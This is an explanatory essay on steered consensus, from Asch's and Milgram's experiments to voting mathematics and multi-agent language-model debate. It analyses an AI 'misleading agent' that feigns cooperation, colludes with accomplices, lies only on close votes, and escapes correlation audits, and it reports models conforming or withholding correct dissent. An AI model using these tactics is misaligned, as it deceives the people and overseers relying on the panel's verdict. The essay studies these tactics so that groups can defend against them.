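# Dissent, minority influence and independence as defenses against steered consensus

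## What it means to steer a group's consensus

Committees and juries often settle a question by talking until they agree, or by talking and then voting, and in the last few years groups of AI agents have begun to do the same. Steered consensus is agreement that a member or an outsider has deliberately pushed the group towards, regardless of what the evidence supports. Social psychologists have studied since the 1950s how a majority sways an individual and what helps the individual resist. Computer scientists are now repeating many of their experiments on AI language models.

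A panel of five has to decide whether a software update is safe to install. The members might be engineers, or they might be AI agents, each a language model that receives the question and reads what the others write. The update has a flaw, so the right answer is no. Four members are trying to answer correctly, but the fifth is trying to get the update installed. It is polite, seems to weigh the code like everyone else, and argues for "safe". A member like this, human or AI, is a misleading agent, which means it tries to lead the others to a wrong answer while appearing to cooperate. Three votes carry the decision, so it needs two other members to vote "safe", whether or not it changes their minds.

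### Two reasons to go along

A member who has spotted the flaw and then hears everyone else call the update safe may start to doubt the flaw is real, since so many careful readers would be unlikely to miss it. Or the member may stay sure of the flaw and vote "safe" anyway to avoid holding everybody up. In 1955 Deutsch and Gerard named these two pressures in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is influence to meet other people's expectations, where meeting them brings approval and failing to meet them brings coldness or ridicule. Either can produce conformity, which means changing one's answer, in public or in private, to match other people's.

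A member may vote for the update because they are afraid to stand alone or because they have sincerely come to believe it is safe. The vote looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. A secret ballot helps the first member by letting them dissent without visibly standing alone, but it doesn't change what the second member believes.

Deutsch and Gerard tried to raise the normative pressure on their subjects without changing the information they had. The subjects sat in separate booths and judged the lengths of lines after seeing what they took to be three other people's answers, many of them wrong. Thirteen subjects given no further instructions averaged 5.92 errors in the direction of the others' answers, out of a possible 24. Another fifteen were told that they formed a group and that the five most accurate of twenty groups would win theater tickets. Their average more than doubled,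 to 12.47, even though copying a wrong answer could only lower the group's accuracy. The prize might also have increased informational influence by making the others seem more careful and so more believable. But seven of the fifteen said without prompting that they had felt an obligation to the group, and nobody in the other condition did.

Informational influence applies fairly easily to language models. Deutsch and Gerard compared it to trusting a measuring instrument. Someone who misjudges the lengths of two lines and then gets a different reading from a reliable machine will probably accept the machine's reading, even without social pressure. Similarly, a model that reads four answers before writing its own has four more pieces of evidence, good or bad.

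Models could plausibly show normative influence even though they have no colleagues to face, because they learn from human writing, in which people often defer to one another, and developers then train them further on human ratings. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested for this in six models, the newest of them OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each model read that it was one of twenty people voting on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room, that it privately preferred one fruit, and that some of the others had chosen the other fruit. The question has no right answer. When one sentence in the prompt said the ballot was named instead of secret, four of the six models conformed more. When the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review, five did. Five also conformed more when given an informational cue, that the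 others had inspected the room's walls and lighting. The exception in the last two cases was the small Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly conformed.

So these models show the outward pattern of normative influence. We can't safely conclude that they mind disapproval, since a model continuing a story about a named ballot may simply write what people in such stories do. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants to steer the panel.

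### Asch's lines

The experiment that Deutsch and Gerard adapted is still the standard demonstration of how far other people's agreement alone can move a person. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, seated groups of seven to nine male students in a classroom and asked them to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line. All but one were confederates, students whom Asch had rehearsed beforehand. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else before answering. On six of the 18 comparisons, including the first two, the confederates answered correctly, which made them look trustworthy. On the other twelve, the critical trials, they all clearly named the same wrong line, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches, and did not argue for their answer.

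Thirty-seven control subjects wrote down their judgments without knowing anyone else's, and got 0.7 percent of the critical comparisons wrong. The 123 subjects who faced a unanimous majority got 36.8 percent wrong, but they varied very widely. Twenty-nine (24 percent) never yielded, while 35 erred on eight or more of the twelve trials, including six who erred on every one. Asch emphasized the resistance at least as much as the yielding, and pointed out that most answers were correct even under this pressure.

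In interviews afterwards, some subjects who had yielded said they had known the right answer but had not wanted to stand out. Others had decided that something must be wrong with their own eyes. Both kinds of influence were probably at work in the same room. The confederates gave no reasons, and the group had no joint decision to make. Asch therefore isolated the influence of visible agreement from that of argument, while members of a real panel face both together.

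*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 experiments from 17 countries that repeated Asch's design, with 4,627 participants, most of them students. On average, subjects conformed on 29 percent of critical trials, and individual experiments ranged from 0 to 60 percent. In experiments that used Asch's own lines and live confederates, the figure was 25 percent, noticeably below his. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries where people put more weight on the group than on the individual.

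An obvious objection is that the lines are trivial and subjects lose nothing by answering wrongly. Franzen and Mader (2023) addressed both points in *The power of social influence*, with 210 subjects in Bern, each seated with five confederates. Without payment, the error rate on critical trials was 33 percent, though some of these errors may have been honest misjudgments, since some of the lines differed only slightly. Paying subjects one Swiss franc for each correct answer lowered the rate to 25 percent. The same subjects then answered political questions after the confederates had all said yes or all said no. When the confederates favored more power for trade unions, 72 percent of subjects also favored it, compared with 29 percent when the confederates opposed it. Over five such questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points.

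Language models also conform to a group. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models the unanimous wrong answers of seven supposed peers on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's lines. On average, a model switched from the answer it had given alone to the peers' wrong one 13.3 percent of the time, or 6.7 percent when the prompt told it to reason before answering. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, conformed 40.8 percent of the time, and none of the others went above 16.9 percent. The 13.3 percent average does not show that models are two or three times as independent as students, because most of the nine tasks are exam questions and logic puzzles rather than comparisons of lines that anyone can see.

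### How AI agents discuss a question

In that experiment the model saw its peers' answers once. Agents that work together usually go back and forth, and much of the research on them uses a procedure known as multi-agent debate, which Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced. The name suggests two sides and a judge, but the procedure has neither. In the version that ends with a vote, it goes like this:

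1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. A program copies each agent's answer and reasoning into the prompts of the others.
3. Each agent writes a new answer, using the question, its own previous answer and the previous answers of the others.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds, often two.
5. The answer that most agents give in the last round becomes the group's answer.

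In one of Du and colleagues' examples, two agents count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answers 225 and the other gives the correct answer, 595. After reading the other's work, the first agent changes its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. On arithmetic problems, three agents debating for two rounds were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a single agent and 69 percent for a majority vote without debate.

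Nothing in the procedure stops agents from giving up right answers for wrong ones. Du and colleagues noted that the models were rather "agreeable", perhaps because of their training, and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among three older models in various combinations, with no agent trying to mislead the others. On a set of common-sense questions, the vote after the debate was less accurate than the vote before it in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 points, and agents frequently switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

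Group members sometimes hold different facts, so they can't always skip discussion. The extreme case is a hidden profile, a task in which the group can find the best option only if members pool facts that each holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, devised it for experiments on people. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a small version with three members and two job candidates, A and B. All three members know the same three points in B's favor. Each also knows two points in A's favor, one that everybody knows and one that nobody else knows. Each member therefore sees B ahead three to two, but A leads four to three once they pool their facts.

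Groups are bad at combining what their members know, because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows and what fits their initial preferences. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, summarized in *Consilience* (2026), found that when members held different facts, groups spent much more of their discussion on the facts they shared than on the ones they didn't. These groups were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks that split information among language models in this way. Li, Naito and Shirado built it after groups of models consistently failed the first few tasks they tried.

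A misleading agent can exploit a hidden profile without lying, by withholding the fact only it knows and keeping the conversation on the facts everyone shares. An early vote doesn't protect the group here, because every honest member starts out favoring the wrong option.

### Three ways to steer

On the panel of five, the member who wants the update installed can act alone by writing a confident, detailed and wrong explanation of why the flaw is harmless. It has to rely on argument because it has no majority behind it. Bond and Smith recount that Asch found very little conformity with a majority of one or two and much more with a majority of three. But a lone persuader in multi-agent debate has a means of influence that Asch's confederates never used, because the procedure presents its reasoning to every other agent with instructions to take it into account.

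An agent with accomplices can instead feign agreement, as Asch's confederates did. Three matching opinions look like three separate readings of the code, even though one agent settled all three in advance. The accomplices' apparent identity also makes some difference. Soffer and colleagues found that conformity rose from 13.3 to 16.7 percent when the wrong majority carried the model's own group label, and fell to 7.6 percent when it carried another group's. Colluding agents therefore have a reason to appear to belong to the target's group.

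The remaining way to steer a consensus is to control what the members see, which works even if every member is honest. Deutsch and Gerard did this in their experiment. Four real subjects at a time sat in the booths, each believing he was Subject 3, and watched lights that supposedly showed the other three's answers. A hidden accomplice worked the lights, so all four subjects could be right and each would still see the other three apparently disagree with him.

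In multi-agent debate, whoever runs the program that copies answers between agents has the same control and can drop, change or invent an answer. When the answers are too long for the prompt, Wynn and colleagues have a model summarize them, and the summary could also omit a dissenting argument. The person running the program can falsify the background as well. Bito and colleagues inserted an invented record of earlier meetings in which the others had sided with one speaker, and four of the six models then followed that speaker more often. The seven peers in Soffer and colleagues' experiment were also only text that the experimenters had written, so results of that kind apply to tampering at least as directly as to collusion.

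### The defenses

Some defenses put disagreement into the group. An ally breaks the majority's unanimity by giving the answer that the member under pressure thinks is correct, as a partner did in one of Asch's variations. A consistent minority holds to its position, hoping to change the majority's views, an effect psychologists call minority influence. A real dissenter disagrees because they believe the majority is wrong. A devil's advocate is someone the group appoints to argue against its preferred option, whatever that person believes. An assigned dissenter is an AI agent instructed to disagree with the others.

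Other defenses change how the group collects its answers, or who gives them. Separate votes record each member's answer before any member sees another's. Anonymous answers hide who said what, an idea related to Asch's earlier variation with written answers. A mixed panel combines agents built on different AI models, in the hope that they will not all make the same mistakes.

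## What the mathematics of voting and discussion predicts

The case for separate votes and for panels of different models goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then, as the number of voters grows (staying odd to avoid ties), the majority's chance of being right rises and approaches 100 percent.

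If each of the five panel members judging the software update is right 70 percent of the time, and they vote without talking, the majority is right 83.7 percent of the time. That figure is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three members are right (30.9 percent), exactly four are (36.0 percent) and all five are (16.8 percent), before rounding. The vote is more accurate than any one member because when one member is wrong, enough of the others are usually right to outvote them.

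When each member is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that adding voters makes a majority vote less accurate. If each member is right 30 percent of the time, a vote of five is right only 16.3 percent of the time. A hidden profile puts honest members in this position, so a vote before discussion would be more likely to be wrong than a single member.

### One bad vote

If one of the five members is replaced by a misleading agent that always votes "safe", at least three of the four honest members have to be right for the group to be right. This happens 65.2 percent of the time, which is less often than one honest member deciding alone would be right.

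The misleading agent does more damage if it can also talk. Suppose its argument persuades each colleague who had the right answer to switch with probability 0.2, and nobody switches the other way. Each honest member then votes correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and at least three of the four do so only 40.7 percent of the time. After a second round of equally effective persuasion, the figure is 24 percent. These numbers assume that the argument works or fails on each colleague independently. Four copies of one model might all react the same way. If a single round of argument convinces everyone with probability 0.2 and otherwise convinces no one, the vote is right 52 percent of the time.

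A larger panel helps a great deal against the bad vote, and much less against the talk:

| Panel size | All members honest | One always votes wrong | That member also persuades (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.7% | 65.2% | 40.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 85.0% | 53.0% |
| 51 | over 99% | over 99% | about 76% |

A misleading agent has only one vote however large the panel is, but its argument reaches every member who reads it. Under these assumptions, a panel with one persuasive misleading agent needs about 80 members to do as well as a panel of five honest members. If members voted separately, the panel would perform as shown in the second-to-last column instead of the last.

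A standard model of this kind of influence is the opinion-leader model, in which each voter copies a leader with some probability and otherwise follows their own judgment. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives a limit on how much copying a large group can withstand, even if the leader is always wrong. Let Δ be the probability that a voter, left alone, chooses the right answer minus the probability that they choose the wrong one. If the probability of copying is below Δ/(1 + Δ), the group becomes almost certain to choose the right answer as it grows. For voters who are right 70 percent of the time, Δ is 0.4 and the limit is 2/7, or about 0.29. The persuader in the table is below that limit, so enough extra members will outweigh its influence. If it turned colleagues with probability 0.3, a large enough panel would almost certainly be wrong.

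In Karge's formulas, copying a leader produces a covariance between votes equal to the squared probability of copying times p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the leader's accuracy. When the leader is about as accurate as the voters, an auditor could detect this correlation by comparing votes across many questions. If the leader is always wrong, as a consistent liar would be, p̂ and the covariance are both zero, so an auditor who checks only for correlated votes would miss the copying. The honest members would look less accurate than they are.

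### Shared errors

Even honest members who never speak to one another can make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that secret votes are statistically independent. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the voters may have read the same misleading document or learned the same faulty method. AI agents built on the same model also share their training.

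Suppose the panel's questions come in two kinds. On four fifths of them, each member is right 85 percent of the time. The rest contain a trap, and each member is right only 10 percent of the time. The average is still 70 percent, but a majority vote of five members is now right 78 percent of the time instead of 83.7. Adding members improves the result on the ordinary questions but worsens it on the traps, so no panel, however large, can be right more than 80 percent of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) states the general result that, as a group grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the chance that shared circumstances push its members' accuracy below one half.

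Correlated voters therefore count as a smaller number of independent ones. The usual measure is the effective number of voters, n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), where γ is the correlation between two voters' results. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses an approximation that treats a correlated team as a smaller independent one. Under that approximation, a thousand voters with that correlation who are each right 70 percent of the time produce a right majority roughly nine times in ten, about as often as eleven independent voters.

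*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock predictions by AI models, calculates the exact accuracy of a three-voter majority. If each voter is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 78.4 percent for p = 0.7. In the paper's model of shared errors, this falls to 71.4 percent at a correlation of 0.5 and to 70 percent, the accuracy of a single voter, when all three always agree. Real correlations between AI models can be high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

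Shared errors also make unanimity less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) compares how often a panel is right with how often it looks divided. Five independent members who are each right 70 percent of the time vote unanimously only 17 percent of the time, and when they do, they are right 98.6 percent of the time. On the questions with traps, a panel of five is unanimous 47 percent of the time, and a unanimous verdict is right only 75 percent of the time. A user trying to recognize a steered consensus can't tell from five matching answers whether the panel's members were independent or shared the same errors.

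Over many questions, though, a panel may split less often than independent voters would, even after adjusting for easy questions and unequal accuracy. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a "dissent deficit" and treat it as evidence that something links the votes. The deficit doesn't identify the link, because either common training or a document that an outsider had planted in every member's prompt would produce it.

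### Why debate leaves the average belief where it was

So far the members have exchanged no useful information. Multi-agent debate has them discuss the question in the hope that this will move them towards the truth. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Debate or Vote* that a plain majority vote accounted for most of the accuracy usually credited to debate, and they built a model to explain why.

In the model, each agent keeps a weight for every possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. An agent with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one answers correctly 70 percent of the time. After each round, every agent looks at all the answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer.

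Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, so their belief in the right answer is 70 percent. If four of them answer correctly, every agent's weights become 11 and 4, and its belief rises to 73.3 percent. If only two do, the weights become 9 and 6, and the belief falls to 60 percent. On average 3.5 of the five answers are right, so the expected belief is (7 + 3.5)/(10 + 5), which is still 70 percent. The same holds for any starting weights. If the total weight is S, the belief is p and there are N agents, the expected belief after a round is (pS + pN)/(S + N), which equals p.

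Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its current value, whatever has happened so far. The agents are learning from answers that their own beliefs generated. A round of debate may by chance contain more or fewer right answers than usual, and later rounds will build on that chance result, but the agents have received no new evidence about the question.

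The result concerns an agent's average belief, and debate can still make the group's vote less accurate. With the weights above, the vote is right 83.7 percent of the time before any debate and 82.6 percent of the time after one round. After debate, all five agents have seen the same lucky or unlucky sample of answers, so their errors are no longer independent.

Choi and colleagues compared the martingale model with real debates by tracking the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds. With the small language model Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy stayed at 80.2 percent on medical exam questions and rose from 82.3 to 83.4 percent on common-sense questions. On formal logic it fell from 49.4 to 40.5 percent, whereas the martingale model predicts that average accuracy stays about the same. The model seems to be a fair first approximation, but with exceptions large enough to matter.

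The proof works only if each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it hears, itself included. This condition holds when identical agents all hear one another, but it can fail when agents are arranged in a line or a ring and hear only their neighbors. When the agents are not identical but all hear one another, an individual's belief may drift, but the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if everyone starts with the same total weight.

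A misleading agent breaks the assumptions more thoroughly, because it never updates and doesn't draw its answers from a belief it shares with the others. If one of the five agents gives the wrong answer every round, the four honest agents' expected belief in the right answer falls from 70 percent to 65.3 percent after one round, 62.1 after two and 56.0 after five. It drops below one half in the eleventh round and keeps falling towards zero. The misleading agent can do this by repetition alone, without arguments, because the others count its answer as new evidence every time.

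The same arithmetic applies to a member who refuses to give up the right answer. If one of the four honest agents becomes that stubborn, the others' belief in the right answer drifts towards one half instead of zero. Choi and colleagues tested an idealized version in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68 percent, compared with 50 percent in ordinary debate. Nobody can use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the answer in advance. In their practical substitute, agents keep an answer that matches the previous round's majority. This also did better than ordinary debate on average, but if accomplices created the majority, agents would keep the wrong answer.

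Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, propose two other ways around the martingale. The first is to generate extra initial answers and start the debate from a varied selection, which makes it more likely that someone proposes the right answer. The second is to have agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 and give confident answers more weight. If right answers come with higher confidence than wrong ones, beliefs drift towards the truth. Zhu and colleagues train the agents to report their confidence accurately, which is a reasonable way to handle honest overconfidence, but a misleading agent can still gain extra weight by reporting 10 every time.

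### When a correct minority can grow

In Choi and colleagues' model, agents always answer from their own beliefs. The panel member who has spotted the flaw and votes "safe" to avoid standing alone does something different, and Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, put that behavior at the center of their model. Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, and the others see only the statement. There are two possible answers, and four rates govern what happens:

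- An agent whose belief conflicts with the majority it sees withholds with probability c, meaning that it states the majority's answer. Otherwise it states its own.
- An agent that withholds comes to believe what it stated with probability a.
- An agent that states its own belief may reconsider. The probability is ρ times the share of visible statements that disagree with it.
- Reconsideration ends at the right answer with probability r.

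Mansuri and colleagues then ask whether a correct minority can overturn a wrong majority. They take the hardest case, a large group in which almost everyone is wrong, and work out whether the correct minority grows or disappears.

An agent that is right but sees only disagreement withholds its view with probability c, and then remains right in private with probability 1 − a. It speaks up with probability 1 − c, but may then reconsider and go wrong, so it remains right with probability 1 − ρ(1 − r).

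Speaking up also has an effect on others. If every agent sees q statements, then q agents see this one, and for each of them it makes up 1/q of what they see. Each therefore reconsiders because of it with probability ρ/q, and together they produce ρr new correct believers on average. Adding the pieces gives the number of correct believers that one correct believer leads to:

c(1 − a) + (1 − c)[1 − ρ(1 − r) + ρr]

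Write γ for ρ(2r − 1), the net correction rate, which is the rate at which voiced disagreement moves agents to the right answer minus the rate at which it moves them away. The total simplifies to 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ. The minority grows if this is more than 1, so the gain from speaking, (1 − c)γ, has to exceed the loss from withholding, ca. Solving for c gives the critical withholding rate:

c* = γ/(γ + a)

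With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, c* is about 0.55. If agents withhold 40 percent of the time, the total is 1 − 0.20 + 0.36 = 1.16 and the correct minority grows. If they withhold 70 percent of the time, it is 1 − 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.83 and the minority dies out. (Statements lag a round behind beliefs, so the actual growth and decline are somewhat slower, but the threshold is the same.)

If agents never come to believe what they say to fit in, a is zero and c* is 1, so any amount of speaking up is enough in the end. Silence does lasting damage only when the silent agents change their minds. But if voiced disagreement is no more likely to lead to the right answer than to the wrong one, γ is zero or less, and no amount of speaking up will correct the group. Speaking up therefore helps only if the other agents can recognize a good reason when they read one.

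Above c*, the group can still settle on the right answer, but it can also settle on the wrong one, depending on how many members start out right. Withholding does the most harm to a group that starts out wrong or that someone has already pushed toward the wrong answer.

### Testing the threshold

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on nine language models, ranging from the old GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their main task was a hidden profile in which five copies of a model formed a hiring panel. A shared briefing listed three points for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each agent also held private notes, and zero to three of the five had enough notes to see which candidate was stronger. In each of three rounds, every agent made a public recommendation and could reveal one note.

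To measure withholding, the program asked each agent the question again in a separate query and promised that nobody on the panel would see the answer. It counted an agent as withholding when its last private answer had opposed the visible majority but its next public answer agreed with the majority. If the agent's new private answer had also moved to the majority's side, the program counted the agent as having adopted the majority's view.

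The panels worked under three versions of the instructions. The first asked for honesty and told the agents that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". The second added nothing. The third said that contradicting the group would have bad consequences and that the agents' evaluation would depend partly on team cohesion. Withholding was more common under the third version than under the first. The gain from discussion (the accuracy of the final vote minus that of the vote before discussion) shrank as withholding rose above each panel's own critical rate.

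That is only a correlation, so Mansuri and colleagues recorded their predictions and then set the withholding rate directly in four of the models. When the program replaced every public answer with the visible majority's, the gain from discussion nearly vanished. When it published the private answers instead, the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private, so there was no hidden dissent to reveal. A defense that makes it safe for agents to share their private answers can't do much for models like these.

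The reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, withheld less than the others but stayed above their critical rate under all three instructions. They readily adopted the majority's answer in private, which raised a and lowered c*. When Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off in five models and set it as low as possible in a sixth, the gain from discussion and the net correction rate rose in all six. Reasoning models also tended to reveal the notes that supported their own choice and keep back the ones that would have corrected the panel. Stronger reasoning made a wrong consensus harder to undo in these panels, though it may well help an agent working alone.

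The ordering that the threshold predicts held up on two other sets of tasks, HiddenBench and a set of medical diagnoses, but was unclear on a third, made up of multi-step factual questions. The exact position of the threshold, c*, is less certain. The estimate of the parameter a depends on whether the private answer comes from a separate query or from the same reply as the public one. The measured withholding rate also includes agents that a good argument had persuaded, since they had opposed the majority and then joined it. For the reasoning models, the private answer had also moved in most of the rounds counted as withholding. Mansuri and colleagues acknowledge that the private answers are themselves replies to a prompt and may not show what a model believes.

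The model also underestimated how often panels recovered from a wrong start. They recovered when someone revealed a decisive note, which the equations do not account for.

### What the models leave out

For honest groups, the largest omission from all these models is evidence. A statement in them is either right or wrong and comes without reasons, so a careful proof that the software is flawed counts the same as a guess. The models therefore underestimate how well groups decide when members can check one another's work. They probably also overestimate how well groups decide when facing a fluent liar, whose bad argument may count for more than one vote.

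When a question has only two possible answers, every mistake supports the same wrong one. With more answers, honest mistakes scatter, and Choi and colleagues show that a large enough group can then choose correctly even when each member is right less than half the time, as long as the right answer is the most common one. For example, a right answer with 40 percent of the votes beats four wrong answers with 15 percent each. Accomplices can undo this protection by agreeing in advance on which wrong answer to support.

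Condorcet's voters and the agents in Choi's and Mansuri's models make mistakes, and Mansuri's may hide their beliefs, but none of them wants the group to be wrong. The bad voter in the table above is a crude way to add a member who lies, and the withholding model allows a similar change. If a fifth of the group always states the wrong answer and never reconsiders, a correct statement wins over a fifth fewer people. With ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, which give the γ of 0.6 used earlier, the effective correction rate falls to 0.44 and the critical withholding rate falls from 0.55 to 0.47. The misleading agents therefore prevent a group that withholds half the time from correcting itself.

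The misleading agent also keeps the group from settling on the right answer after reaching it. When the four honest members of a five-member panel agree on the right answer, each still sees one dissenting statement every round. With the same numbers as before, each has a 5 percent chance per round of switching to a wrong answer.

Even this agent is unrealistically simple, because it lies every time and never adapts. A capable agent could build up a good record by answering honestly on most questions, and lie only where the vote is close. It could also try to change the rates themselves. The experimenters' cohesion instruction raised withholding, and a panel member could write much the same thing in the discussion, urging everyone to be constructive and reach agreement. The equations assume that c, a and γ are fixed for a group, so they leave out a misleading agent's attempts to change them.

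## Human experiments on a single ally

Choi and colleagues' equations treat a member who refuses to give up the right answer as just one more vote. Asch added such an ally to his experiments with lines and found that one can matter much more than that to a person under pressure from a group.

Asch reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) that a partner who answered correctly cut subjects' errors from 36.8 percent to about 9 percent. The partner was either a second unsuspecting subject or a confederate told to answer correctly throughout. FORRT's *Conformity*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives error rates of 5 percent with a confederate and 32 percent without a partner. The rate with a confederate is probably lower because an unsuspecting partner is under the same pressure as the subject and may sometimes give in.

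The drop in errors with a partner can't be due to the majority being one person smaller. When Asch varied the number of opponents, subjects erred 3.6 percent of the time against one, 13.6 percent against two and 31.8 percent against three. With larger majorities, up to 15 people, the rate stayed between 31 and 37 percent. Removing one person from a majority of seven should make almost no difference as long as the other six still agree. Subjects with one partner against a large majority also erred less often than subjects alone against two people.

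Making the majority's mistake more obvious did not protect subjects as well as an ally did. Asch kept increasing the difference between the lines, hoping to find a point at which everyone would reject the wrong answer, but some subjects still yielded when the majority was off by seven inches.

The subjects liked their partners and said they inspired confidence, but denied that the partner was the reason they had stayed independent. Asking panel members whether they needed an ally would therefore be a poor way to find out.

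### Dissenters who are also wrong

A truthful partner contradicts the majority and also confirms what the subject sees. To find out which matters, Asch had a confederate disagree with both the majority and the subject. Two of the three lines were wrong, so the majority could choose one and the dissenter the other.

In one version, the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose one that was also wrong, but by less. Subjects' errors fell by about a third, and most of the remaining errors matched the dissenter's. Subjects must therefore have chosen the majority's answer at least two thirds less often, but many switched to the dissenter's answer instead of the correct one.

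In the other version the majority took the middle line and the dissenter chose the worst. Errors dropped to 9 percent, about the same as with a truthful partner, although this dissenter was more wrong than anyone else in the room. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the majority's answer was also less extreme than in the first version.)

In judgments of length, people seem to conform less mainly because the dissenter breaks the majority's unanimity. The dissenter's answer affects what they say instead. Hardly anyone wants to follow an absurd answer, so subjects rely on their own eyes, whereas a moderately wrong answer gives them a comfortable compromise.

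The psychologists Vernon Allen and John Levine took this further with an ally who gave the right answers but wore thick glasses and complained that he couldn't see the lines well. Subjects still conformed less than they did without him, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan. He can't have told them much about the lines, but he could keep them from being the only person to disagree.

A partner with good eyesight helped more than the one with thick glasses, so information mattered too. Both pressures Deutsch and Gerard named are probably involved. Any companion makes dissent less lonely, and a competent one also gives the subject a reason to think the majority is mistaken.

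### Facts and opinions

A wrong dissenter is much less useful for reducing conformity when the question is a matter of opinion. *Extreme dissent, conformity reduction and the bases of social influence* describes an experiment in which an electrical signaling apparatus showed female undergraduates what they believed were other people's answers. A dissenter who gave the correct answer to visual questions, or the popular answer to opinion questions, reduced conformity on both. A dissenter whose answers were even more extreme than the majority's reduced it significantly only on the visual questions. This result fitted earlier data but cast doubt on how widely Allen and Levine's explanation for the effect on visual questions applies.

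One plausible reason for the difference is that a subject judging lines can always look at them again, so once somebody breaks the group's unanimity, the subject has the evidence needed to answer correctly. People judging an opinion often have nothing to look at again. They decide whether their view is reasonable partly by whether anyone shares it, and a dissenter with an even stranger view doesn't share it.

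The panel judging the software update must decide whether the code contains a flaw, which is a matter of fact, and whether the flaw is serious enough to delay the update, which is partly a matter of judgment. Almost any open disagreement could encourage a member to trust their own reading on the factual question. On the question of delay, a member who wants to wait may need someone else who does too, and a colleague who wants to abandon the whole project may not help.

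### Allies who desert or leave

In the experiments so far, the dissenter disagreed with the majority throughout. Asch also tried a partner who answered correctly on the first six trials and then joined the majority. While they had the partner's support, 18 of 27 subjects were completely independent. When he changed sides, the subjects' errors rose abruptly, to about the level of subjects who had faced a unanimous majority from the start. Asch was surprised that six trials of resisting the group had not made them more independent.

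He suspected that the desertion itself had caused some of the errors. In another variation, the partner left for an appointment with the dean, which had been announced at the start. Errors rose after he left, but less than after a desertion. A partner who deserts seems to have reconsidered what he saw, but one who leaves has never taken back his answers, so the subject can still think of him as someone who saw the same thing.

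Asch also had the other group members start out answering correctly and then switch to wrong answers a few at a time, until the subject stood alone on the sixth trial. Subjects were almost always independent while at least one person still agreed with them, and conformed much more once the last one had switched. An honest member of such a group might not notice the danger, since each switch looks like ordinary persuasion and the pressure jumps only with the last one.

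### Milgram's rebels

Stanley Milgram tested whether allies also help people resist an authority. In his experiments, begun at Yale in 1961, an experimenter told the subject to act as a teacher and give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In the baseline version, subjects could hear him protesting from another room, and 25 of 40 went on to the maximum of 450 volts.

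In another version of Milgram's experiment, the subject was one of three teachers, and the other two were confederates. The first confederate refused to continue at 150 volts, after the learner's first vehement protest, and sat down elsewhere in the room. The second did the same at 210 volts, and the experimenter told the subject to carry on alone. Only 4 of 40 subjects continued to the highest voltage, according to *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014), which brings together the results of Milgram's many variations. Obedience fell from 62.5 percent to 10 percent.

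Peers who urged the subject to obey had much less effect. In that version, 29 of 40 subjects reached the maximum, four more than in the baseline. Haslam and colleagues analyzed 21 of the variations and found eight factors that made a difference, including peer pressure to disobey but not peer pressure to obey.

But the rebels did more than an ally in Asch's experiments. They explained their refusal, they showed that nothing bad happened to people who refused, and by leaving they made the subject solely responsible for the shocks. There were also two of them, so a subject who stopped was siding with a majority of the three teachers. One told Milgram that he had quit because he didn't want to seem callous to the other two men, which is conformity even if it led him to do the right thing. Most of the subjects who stopped denied that the others had been decisive, much as Asch's subjects had.

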